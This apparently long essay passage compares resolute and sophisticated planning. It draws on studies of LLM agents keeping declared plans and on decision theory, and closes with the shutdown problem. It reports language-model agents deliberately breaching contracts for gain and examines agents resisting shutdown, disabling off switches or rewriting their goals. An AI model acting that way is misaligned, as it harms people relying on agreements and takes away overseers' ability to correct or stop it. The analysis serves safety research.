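Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested how often language-model agents do what they planned, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were 134 household chores in the text simulation ALFWorld, 1,341 web tasks from Mind2Web, 204 from WebArena and 500 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote a plan and then worked in a ReAct loop with the plan in view. A program then matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as kept if it could match every checkable step in the declared order, ignoring extra actions in between.

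The table gives the percentage of plans kept, from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

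On three of the four benchmarks, every model kept fewer than half of its plans, and models generally kept longer plans less often. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher rates on WebArena to short plans, but in their table, plans averaged 5.1 to 6.7 steps on WebArena and 4.6 to 5.6 on SWE-bench Verified, where the models kept the fewest plans.

Agents break longer plans more often partly because those plans have more steps to miss. If an agent has an 80% chance of carrying out each step, however long the plan is, it will keep 33% of its five-step plans, 21% of its seven-step plans and 11% of its ten-step plans. The Mind2Web rates are similar, so the number of steps may be the only reason for the decline there. The rates fall faster on ALFWorld, where longer plans tended to be hierarchical, with subgoals inside subgoals. The models kept only 1 to 11% of hierarchical plans. The agents could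 also take no more than 24 actions per task, which left few to spare for a long plan.

The measure is rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35, and the checking program agreed with each of them about as well. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that a plan in the prompt often does not control what the agent does.

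### Putting the plan into the software

Oota and colleagues also built four executors, programs that run the model according to a particular kind of plan:

- The predefined executor has the model write a complete plan and then works through it in order without revising it.
- The sequential executor lets the model revise the rest of the plan after each step.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
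- The search executor writes up to four rival plans, carries out each one from a fresh start and has a judge pick the best run.

With DeepSeek, the share of ALFWorld tasks solved rose from 0.48 with the plan in the prompt to 0.92 with the search executor, which did best. On SWE-bench Verified, the share rose from 0.36 to 0.44 with the hierarchical executor, which did best there. But neither gain measures the effect of having to stick to one fixed plan, which only the predefined executor tests.

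| Benchmark | Model | Plan in the prompt | Fixed plan enforced | Best executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.92 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.80 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.60 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.33 (hierarchical) |
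| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.29 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.58 (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.58 (search) |
| WebArena | Gemma | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 (hierarchical) |

Enforcing a fixed plan accounts for about a sixth of DeepSeek's gain on ALFWorld and a seventh of its much smaller gain on SWE-bench, but it made DeepSeek perform worse on WebArena. Gemma benefited most, perhaps because it performed so badly on ALFWorld without an enforced plan.

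The search executor has the advantage of several attempts. When DeepSeek ran on ALFWorld three times without a plan and the same judge picked the best run, it solved 0.53 of the tasks. Even counting a task as solved if any of the three runs succeeded, the figure is only 0.60, so extra attempts alone do not explain the search executor's 0.92. The variety of the plans probably helped. But an agent that tries four plans and keeps the best result is not being resolute, and it needs a world it can reset, whereas the agent with the half-finished project cannot go back to time 0.

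An agent may not finish a plan even when its executor enforces the order of the steps. With the predefined executor, DeepSeek completed every step in 59% of ALFWorld tasks but only 1% of SWE-bench tasks. The hierarchical executor was the most successful on SWE-bench, yet it completed its whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. Its advantage must come from something other than finishing plans, such as how it divides the work or its additional model calls.

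### Committing before the facts are in

A planner that doesn't know all the facts must also decide how far ahead to commit. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies in a nine-room game where the agent knows which room holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. Under the "aggressive" policy, the agent guesses every missing connection, plans the whole route to the coin and replans only when the game rejects a move. Under the "conservative" policy, it plans only as far as its observations allow, for example to the next unexplored room.

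The aggressive agent keeps its plan until the plan proves impossible, much like Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent. With Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, the aggressive and conservative agents had similar success rates. Without information about the layout, the aggressive agents made many more failed attempts and saved few calls to the model. With statistics, such as that room 3 lies west of room 8 in 83% of layouts, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents but still made more failed attempts.

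This test favours full commitment because the researchers calculated the statistics from the same 100 problems they used in the test, so the statistics were accurate. They also withheld the statistics from the conservative agents, so the 40% combines the benefit of committing with the benefit of knowing more. The aggressive agents that wrote formal descriptions for a separate planning program treated likely connections almost as facts, which would cause trouble if the statistics were wrong.

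In a household game, where the agents could rely on common sense about where objects usually are, full plans again needed fewer calls. Huang and colleagues recommend committing to a full plan when the agent has good information and mistakes are easy to undo, and planning cautiously when a failed action would have serious consequences. They also tried a mixed policy that starts with full plans and turns cautious after a set number of failures. In the version where the model wrote its own route, this policy reduced failed attempts and used almost as few calls as full commitment.

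### Forgetting, error and good sense

Resolute choice matters when an agent remembers its plan and can follow it, but would now prefer to do something else. Most of the departures above probably have other causes.

**Forgetting.** An agent may lose track of its plan as other text accumulates. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard instructions contain a four-phase plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the change. Here the plan comes from the developer and not from the model. The researchers scored each run by

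compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

where coverage is the share of the four phases that appear, order is the share that appear in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has a coverage of 2/4, an order of 2/4 and a fidelity of 1, so it scores 0.63 although it skipped half the plan.

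When the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, the agents violated it less and fixed more bugs. The reminders added no information about the bug, so the improvement suggests that the plan had been losing influence as the run went on. Rehearsal similarly helped people keep their if-then plans.

Agents also act partly from habit. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training, and they did better than agents given a bad plan. Adding sensible phases that did not fit those routines, such as running the existing tests before starting, sometimes made performance worse.

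An agent may try to follow its plan and fail. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, examined the planning, execution and replanning of three small models on 104 tasks on live websites. They found that the main obstacle was execution, or turning a subgoal such as "filter by price" into the right clicks and text entries. Someone who compared only the plan with the outcome could mistake such a failure for a change of mind.

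Some departures from a plan are useful adaptations. In one of the ALFWorld runs that Oota and colleagues describe, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. Its plan contained one route in case the tomato was in the fridge and another in case it was on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and found the tomato there. It was right not to carry out both routes. But it then failed to complete the task. It opened, closed and inspected the microwave over and over, and the run ends before it reaches the garbage can.

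Models also include unnecessary steps in their plans. In the study by Aghzal and colleagues, the models' plans in ordinary language had 5.5 subgoals on average, while plans based on human experts' notes for the same tasks had 3.0. About 29% of the models' steps matched nothing in the human plans. Under a strict measure, an agent that skips a redundant step has deviated from its plan, even though skipping it doesn't hurt the agent's performance on the task.

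Liu and colleagues found higher compliance with the plan in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that did not. This correlation alone does not show that keeping to the plan causes success, since an easy bug makes both more likely. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower. But success fell when the researchers removed the standard plan, which is better evidence that the plan helps.

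An agent can also be too slow to abandon a plan. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 planning problems, ten of which had no solution. The models recognised that a problem was unsolvable in only 8.9% of attempts. When they acted step by step, they checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. The researchers compare the models to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which carry out their intentions without reconsidering them. The four models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which lack the long-reasoning training that newer models receive, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

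None of these experiments was designed to reveal a changed preference. The user sets one goal that stays the same throughout the task, and no tempting reward appears halfway. A test of resolve would need something like the half-finished project, where an agent that had planned to wait for 10 is offered an immediate 6.

### Agents that break contracts

Contracts provide a closer test, because one side can often gain by breaking an agreement after the other has done its part. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play a customer or a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in six weeks and the caterer delivers in the other five. Prices can change, ingredients can spoil and deliveries can fall short. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise their own utility.

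The other player was a program that kept the contract as long as the agent did, yet the agents broke the contract first in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived, and its average score was 366, compared with 344 for a program that complied. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 breached in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program that tried to comply breached in about 3%, because a run of bad luck can make delivery impossible.

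The agents breached easy contracts about as often as hard ones, which is evidence against simple error as the explanation. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, done with a language model's help, classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It calculated that losing those payments would cost less than delivering, and stopped delivering. It compared only what it could still gain and lose, as separability requires.

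Breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1% when the agents were given short instructions. One instruction told them to avoid being the first to break the contract. Another told them that they were in a repeated game and that a breach could lose them future contracts. Agents given such instructions also earned less, and suppliers who received both did considerably worse than the compliant program.

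Breaking a contract is different from dropping one's own plan. A breach harms someone who relied on the agreement, so it can be wrong even if it serves the agent well, whereas the loss from dropping a private plan may fall only on the agent. A breach also doesn't show that the agent changed its mind, since a customer may have planned from the start to withhold the last payment. In these games, the agents hadn't negotiated the terms themselves, because the researchers wrote the contracts in advance to separate performance from negotiation.

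### When compliance is rational

Sajja and colleagues argue formally that a resolute agent should keep its contracts. In their simplest game, another party decides whether to accept a contract, and the agent then complies or exploits. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Agent | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 0 |
| Both comply | 4 | 4 |
| Agent exploits the other party | 6 | −2 |
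| Agent commits a small breach | 5 | 1 |

Leave the small breach aside for now. The argument needs three conditions:

- both parties do better under the contract than without it;
- the other party would do better with no contract than if the agent exploited it;
- the other party knows which plan the agent has adopted before it decides whether to accept.

If the agent plans to exploit, the other party foresees a payoff of −2 and refuses, so the agent gets 0. If the agent plans to comply, the other party accepts and the agent gets 4, so complying is the better plan. Once the other party has accepted, exploiting would bring 6, but the agent still complies because it treats its plan as binding. An agent that chose afresh at that point would exploit, and a partner who foresaw this would refuse. The argument has the same structure as Gauthier's case of the two farmers, where help depends on a sincere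 assurance.

The argument fails for the small breach. The other party gets 1 from it, which is still better than no contract, so it accepts even if it knows the agent will breach. The agent then gets 5 instead of 4, so its best plan is to commit the small breach.

The other party may also cheat. Sajja and colleagues show that the agent should then plan to comply only as long as the other party does. If the agent would respond to cheating by stopping all deliveries, and this would leave the other party worse off than complying, the other party has a reason to comply. This threat works poorly near the end of a contract, when the agent has little left to withhold. The risk that the agent will refuse to sign may still deter a late breach, but only if the agent can foresee the breach and it is serious enough to make signing a mistake. Neither threat deters breaches that are both small and late.

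When GPT-5.6 Sol breached, it usually did so late. As a customer facing a cooperative supplier, it complied on 83% of turns before any breach by the supplier, which matches missing one payment out of six. Whether the breach was also small enough that the argument doesn't apply to it depends on the size of the final payment.

Repeated dealings can close some of these gaps. Suppose the parties expect to trade indefinitely, every breach becomes public and one breach ends cooperation for good. Let R be an agent's payoff when both comply, T its payoff from exploiting the other party and P its payoff when neither complies. Complying is then worthwhile if the agent gives the next contract a weight, relative to the present one, of at least

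(T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 6, R = 4 and P = 0, this weight is one third. Here even an agent that chooses afresh every time will comply without needing resolve.

The experiments on contract performance did not meet the conditions for the argument from resolve. The contract was already in force, and the other player could neither refuse it nor see the agent's plan, so a model that breached did not lose a contract by being untrustworthy. The results show that these models do not keep contracts by default when instructed to maximise utility, but they do not show that the models would plan to cheat a partner who could see the plan and refuse the contract.

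### In the model or around it?

Much of an agent's tendency to keep its plans comes from outside the model. The same model may depart from a plan in its prompt but follow the declared order under a predefined executor, because there it has no chance to revise the plan. In Gustafsson's terms, this is the constraint approach, a form of precommitment. The system follows the plan regardless of what the model would have chosen. Reminders and instructions make the model less likely to depart from its plan but don't prevent it from doing so.

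How often an agent keeps its plans still depends on the model. In the same ReAct loop, DeepSeek kept more of its plans than Qwen or Gemma on all four benchmarks. But greater capability doesn't seem to guarantee compliance. The contract study tested stronger models than the studies of declared plans did. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol breached more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash and earned more. Better models should forget less and make fewer mistakes, but they may also be better at detecting when departing from a plan would be beneficial.

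Researchers disagree about where to make improvements. Liu and colleagues want developers to train models to follow the plans they receive, rather than fixed routines for particular tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues would put a separate checker between the model and the world to block impossible actions. Such a checker leaves the agent free to change its plan, unlike a predefined executor. If the agent in the tomato example had committed to the fridge under that executor, it could not have switched to the countertop when it found the fridge empty.

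## Does a planner that keeps its plans need a smaller model of itself?

A language-model agent under a fixed-plan executor never has to predict what it will choose to do at step six, because the software carries out that step regardless. But the plan is useless if the agent can't do what step six requires, and the software has to record which steps the agent has already taken. Keeping to a plan therefore removes the need to predict the agent's later choices, but makes it more important to know what the agent can do and what it has already done.

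It helps to divide that knowledge into five parts.

| Self-knowledge | Sophisticated chooser | Resolute chooser |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Needs it to draw the tree | Needs it to draw the tree |
| What it has already decided | Can ignore it | Needs it at every later point |
| What it will choose at each later point | Needs it to pick a plan | Does not need it |
| How reliably it follows through | Has already counted it in its forecasts | Needs it to judge whether to rely on a plan |
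| How it may be changed | Needs it for accurate forecasts | Needs it to judge whether it will still follow the plan |

Commitment removes only the need to forecast later choices. A resolute chooser has to remember its plan in order to follow it, while a sophisticated chooser can forget its old plans because it works out what is best at every point.

Planners that keep their plans and planners that predict their own deviations both need to know their own abilities. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that a machine needs an accurate model of how it works if it has to check, repair or upgrade itself without help, and they mention space probes far from Earth as an example. A probe with a firm plan to turn its antenna will still fail if it doesn't know that the motor has broken.

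### A clock in place of a forecast

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give formal definitions that show what a planner avoids by committing to its plan. The setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation.

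In their example, an agent can join a gym for a reward of −1 and exercise one step later for a reward of −16, which brings a reward of 30 one step after that. The agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and going home is worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. The naive agent joins and never exercises, the sophisticated agent doesn't join, and the resolute agent joins and exercises.

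To score an action, the resolute agent needs to know its current state and how many steps have passed since it made the plan. One step in, it still gives the effort of exercising a weight of 1/2 and the benefit a weight of 1/3, so exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2. If it had started planning at the gym door, it would have used weights of 1 and 1/2 and gone home. The resolute agent doesn't need to know what it would choose without the plan. The sophisticated agent doesn't need to count steps, but the value of each action depends on what its own policy will do next.

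A forecast of this kind can have more than one right answer. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later ones. A naive agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything.

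A sophisticated agent can make either of two predictions about itself, and each comes true if the agent believes it. If it expects to collect only at odd-numbered steps, it takes the 1/2 immediately, because it expects not to collect at step 2. If it expects to collect only at even-numbered steps, it waits and takes the 2/3. A resolute agent does not have to choose between these predictions. It adopts the plan that is best at the first step, which is to wait once and take the 2/3, and carries it out.

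Lattimore and Hutter also note that the sophisticated agent must know exactly how its weights will change at every later step. They prove that an agent avoids reversals in every environment only if its later weights are all multiples of the ones it started with. A designer can therefore choose any starting weights and fix them to calendar dates. An agent built this way acts as a resolute chooser would, but it needs no willpower because it never wants to leave its plan.

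### Precommitted and equilibrium policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call a policy "precommitted" if it looks best at the start and an "equilibrium" if no later self wants to change it. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, assume that the agent knows from the start what will make its preferences inconsistent. They note that only the equilibrium agent uses this knowledge, which supports the idea that a committed planner can manage with a smaller self-model.

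They still favour equilibrium policies when an agent has no way to commit itself, or when it learns while acting for a person and so should keep its plan open to new information. They also argue that events in a random environment may turn out differently from what the agent expected, and that this is a greater problem for long plans. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a precommitted policy already specifies an action for every state the agent might reach. An unlikely event doesn't make the policy outdated unless it shows that the agent had misunderstood its environment.

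Equilibrium policies are also difficult to learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each update improves the agent's policy. *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) explains that this no longer holds when preferences are inconsistent. In the half-finished project, if an update makes the agent abandon the project at time 1, the self at that time gains, because 6 is better than 5. But the value of starting the project, judged at time 0, falls from 5 to 3.

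Lesmana and Pun deal with this by working backward. Their algorithm improves the choice at the last step, then each earlier choice given the ones that will follow it. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that in some problems without an end date, even those with a finite number of states, an equilibrium may not exist unless the agent randomises. It develops a method that rewards the agent for keeping its choices partly random, so an agent using it would have to forecast its later choices as probabilities. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) shows that repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy can also reach a related kind of equilibrium. But *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress as very limited for agents that act in continuous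 time and have to learn how their environment works.

In simpler problems, an agent may be able to learn the forecast from its own deviations. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) gives a procedure for training a naive agent that must decide when to stop, such as when to sell an asset. Each round of training brings its strategy at least one time step closer to a sophisticated agent's, so a problem with T periods takes at most T − 1 rounds. In the half-finished project, an agent could learn all it needs by abandoning the project once, provided it faced the same choice again.

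A precommitted agent avoids all this only if it can stick to its policy, which takes self-control or a commitment device, as *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) notes.

### When there is nothing to save

Some agents gain nothing from commitment because they have no separate forecast of their own deviations to remove. Skalse and Abate prove that the optimal, resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are the same for an agent that discounts by a constant proportion per step, as Strotz required. This also holds for the agent in the opening section that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, provided its preferences do not reverse.

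For such an agent, predicting itself is the same as solving the tree. The impatient agent from the opening section gives rewards weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. To decide whether starting the project is worthwhile, it has to compare abandoning with continuing at time 1, and it finds that abandoning is better. The same calculation gives it both a plan and a prediction, so it could not plan without predicting itself.

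Even when an agent's preferences reverse, forecasting its later choices may take little extra machinery. Evans and colleagues' naive and sophisticated programs differ only in the discount they apply to the later choice. An agent that can run its own decision procedure on an imagined future therefore already has most of a self-model, though it still has to find out how its later preferences will differ from its present ones.

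The size of the reversal also matters. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a naive agent's loss, judged by its initial weights, is at most the total difference between the weights it uses at successive steps, plus a small amount for rewards in the distant future. Rounding errors in an otherwise consistent agent can therefore do only slight harm. An agent whose weights barely change has little to gain from either forecasting its own choices or resolve.

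### The cost of comparing whole plans

Planning can be harder for an agent that doesn't have to forecast its later choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of four stages, and makes one of two observations after each action. It has 1 choice point at the first stage, 4 at the second, 16 at the third and 64 at the fourth, for a total of 85. Backward induction solves these one at a time.

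An agent that compares whole plans has many more options to consider. With one stage left, it has two plans. With two stages left, each plan specifies one of two actions and, for each of two possible observations, one of the two one-stage plans, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. Each further stage squares the number of plans and doubles the result.

| Stages | Choice points | Whole plans |
|---|---|---|
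| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 341 | 2,147,483,648 |

*On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) shows that, in general, when choices are two-way, the number of plans grows exponentially with the square root of the number of choice points. For expected utility, backward induction finds the best plan without checking every plan. But for some rules related to the one in Jaffray's urn example, finding the best plan is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

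Backward induction is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving its parts once and reusing the answers. At each choice point, it keeps the best continuation and discards the rest. This is safe only if a discarded continuation could not have belonged to the best whole plan, which separability normally guarantees. In the urn example, an agent that solves the heads branch by itself keeps the bet on red and discards the bet on black, so it loses the plan it ranked highest at the start. Jaffray therefore says that an agent that gives up separability must also give up dynamic programming. Comparing every plan instead may be impractical even in medium-sized problems.

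Resolve doesn't always require this extra computation. The gym agent's initial valuation is a sum with one term for each step, so it can solve the tree backward as long as it keeps using its original weights. The difficulty arises when the value of a whole plan can't be split into steps, as with the agent that dislikes unknown odds. Lesmana and Pun describe a similar difficulty for investors who weigh an average return against its variance. Researchers can solve that problem by reformulating it, but the technique is hard to extend. Resolve therefore takes little computation against some kinds of present bias, but may take a great deal for agents with unusual attitudes to risk.

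### Jaffray's shortcuts

Jaffray looks for ways to be resolute without comparing every plan. He aims to avoid dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The agent assigns made-up probabilities, all above zero, to the events and uses backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain. No other plan can dominate this one. After repeating the process a few times with other probabilities, the agent has a short list of undominated plans, which together make up a smaller tree.

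He then describes three levels of cooperation between the agent's successive selves:

- In justifiable choice, each self agrees to stay within the smaller tree but otherwise chooses what it likes. The agent solves this tree as a sophisticated chooser would.
- In unlimited cooperation, each self proposes its favourite continuation, together with a complete undominated plan that contains it. Earlier selves choose among these complete plans, and later selves accept whatever the chosen plan requires.
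- In limited cooperation, a self accepts a continuation only if it is worth no more than a set amount less than the best one it could otherwise get.

Justifiable choice protects the agent from money pumps and from paying to avoid information. It can still lead to a dominated plan, because the selves may combine parts of different good plans into a bad one.

Jaffray doesn't apply this rule to his urn, but the result follows from the earlier figures. The rule removes the fixed bet, because waiting and then betting on black or yellow pays 1 more in every case. So the agent waits, and whichever way the coin lands, its later self bets on red. No other plan dominates this one, but it is worth only 33.3 at the start, compared with 34.3 for the fixed bet. By its own initial valuation, the agent would have done better as an ordinary sophisticated chooser, with no cooperation between its selves.

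Limited cooperation depends on how much each self will give up. After heads, betting on black is worth 27 and betting on red is worth 33.3, so the later self must accept a loss of 6.3 to carry out the original plan. If its limit is 5, it refuses. The procedure fails if every plan on the list is rejected by at least one self.

These shortcuts reduce the number of plans the agent has to compare, but they require the agent to predict itself again. To use them at the start, the agent must know how its later selves will rank their options and, for limited cooperation, how much each will sacrifice. An agent without this knowledge could follow whichever plan on the short list looks best at the start. It wouldn't need to predict its later choices, but it might miss a better plan that wasn't on the list.

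### One number instead of many forecasts

A resolute agent still has to ask how likely it is to follow through. Suppose an agent that starts the half-finished project will continue with probability p and otherwise abandon it. Its expected reward is

10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

The locked reward is 8, so the agent should start the project only if p is greater than one half. Discounting at time 0 doesn't affect this result, because it halves all three rewards.

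More generally, an agent should rely on a plan if

p > (safe option − failed plan) / (completed plan − failed plan)

An agent needs to be more reliable when it has more to lose from failure. For example, if abandoning the project brought only 2 instead of 6, p would have to be above (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or three quarters.

This is the same judgement that Rabinowicz's wise chooser makes when it picks only from plans it expects to carry out. The agent needs only one number here, while a sophisticated chooser may need a forecast for each of 85 choice points. It doesn't have to know that number precisely, since in the original project it should start whether it puts p at 0.6 or 0.9.

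A mistake about p matters when it puts the agent's estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. An agent that believes p is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will start the project and receive 7.2 on average, which is 0.8 less than the locked reward. An agent that makes the opposite mistake will take the 8 and give up a project worth 9.6 on average.

A plan is harder to finish when it involves more temptations. Suppose an agent faces several separate temptations, has the same chance of resisting each, and ends up with 6 if it gives in to any of them. To have a better than even chance of finishing, it must resist each temptation more than 87% of the time if there are five, and more than 93% of the time if there are ten. An agent that kept its plans as rarely as most of the language models in Oota and colleagues' tests should usually take the locked reward.

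To estimate p, a person may also have to predict how much she will want the immediate reward, since she is more likely to abandon the project if it is very tempting. A long record of similar plans could give her the estimate directly, but the record is less useful when the temptation is new. If a program runs its plan without comparing options, p does not depend on temptation, so its designer only has to know how often the program fails to execute a step, which testing can show. The case for a smaller self-model is therefore strongest for a machine that follows its plan regardless of its preferences when it acts.

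### Changes to the agent itself

Even a very reliable agent may damage whatever makes it reliable. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite themselves. In their model, each action has an effect on the world and also selects the policy, or the goal, that will guide the agent's next action. They compared three ways of judging the future:

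- An "ignorant" agent assumes that its present policy will make all its later choices, whatever it does to itself.
- A "hedonistic" agent judges future events by whatever goals it will have then.
- A "realistic" agent judges them by its present goals, but expects its modified self to make the choices.

In one example, a program plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives everything the highest possible score. The hedonistic program uses the command. The realistic program does not, because its current goal is to win and its later self would no longer try to. The ignorant program assigns the same value to using the command and not using it, so it might do either.

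A resolute planner that assumes it will always follow its plans can make the same mistake as the ignorant program. Suppose the agent with the half-finished project can take a shortcut at time 0 that brings an extra reward of 1 but disables the mechanism that keeps it to its plans. If it assumes it will continue the project anyway, it expects a total of 11. But it will abandon the project and get 7, when it could have had 10 without the shortcut. The agent needed to know how the shortcut would affect its ability to keep its plans, even though it didn't need to forecast its choices under normal conditions.

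Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to its policy if it starts with an optimal one. They conclude that an agent that might discover how to modify itself must be able to predict the consequences of doing so. The proof assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions would modify it, and they say future work should have the agent learn this instead.

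Experience alone may not teach an agent this. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained agents to reach a goal on a grid with a bottle of whisky in the way. Drinking it brought a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random, which made the goal harder to reach. The training algorithms differed in how they estimated what would follow an action.

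| Algorithm | What it assumes about the next action | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The agent will take the best one | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The agent will take the one its policy selects | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The agent will take the one that actually occurs | No |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing, since it scores whole policies by their total reward | No |

Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still drank the whisky after 100 million training steps. The random moves had occurred many times during training, but both algorithms valued each situation as if the agent would act as intended. They resemble a planner that assumes it will carry out its plan, whatever its record of carrying out earlier ones. Valuing situations this way was not always a disadvantage, since it also kept the agents from disabling an off switch in another test.

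Small lapses can also build up if an agent is able to change itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the reassuring result for realistic agents depends on perfect choices. They consider an agent that may pick an action worth up to ε less than the best one, and that discounts each further step by a factor γ. By step t, up to a constant factor, its worst possible loss is

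ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but never more than 1/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could still have gained. The loss can grow this large because the agent discounts later harm. At step 1, a loss of 1.7 at step 50 counts for only about 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a modification that causes that loss.

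These figures describe the worst case for an agent that can rewrite itself completely at any time, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also find that other faults do not build up in this way. An agent whose goals are wrong by up to 0.01, but which always makes the best choice according to those goals, loses at most about 0.2 in the same example, however long it runs.

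## Would a planner that keeps its plans be easier or harder for people to correct?

A machine that keeps to its plan when its own preferences change may also keep to it when its operators want it to stop or do something else. AI safety writers treat this danger as part of the shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the task as building agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

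*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists six of these conditions, including backward induction. A resolute planner does not satisfy that condition, so the proof does not cover it. But the planner may be no safer, because it carries out whichever plan it ranks highest. If it prefers to keep running, that plan may begin with disabling the shutdown button.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

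To remove the preference for running longer, Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that we train agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where a life's length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent's preferences are then incomplete. This differs from indifference between a short life and a long one, because one extra paperclip in the long life would make an indifferent agent favour resisting shutdown. Thornley's agent has no preference between the two lives however many paperclips either contains. He defines a lack of preference by behaviour, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options picks between them at random.

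In his main example, the agent cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip and makes a late shutdown more likely.

| When shutdown comes | Chance if it allows shutdown | Paperclips | Chance if it resists | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Late | 10% | 3 | 90% | 2 |

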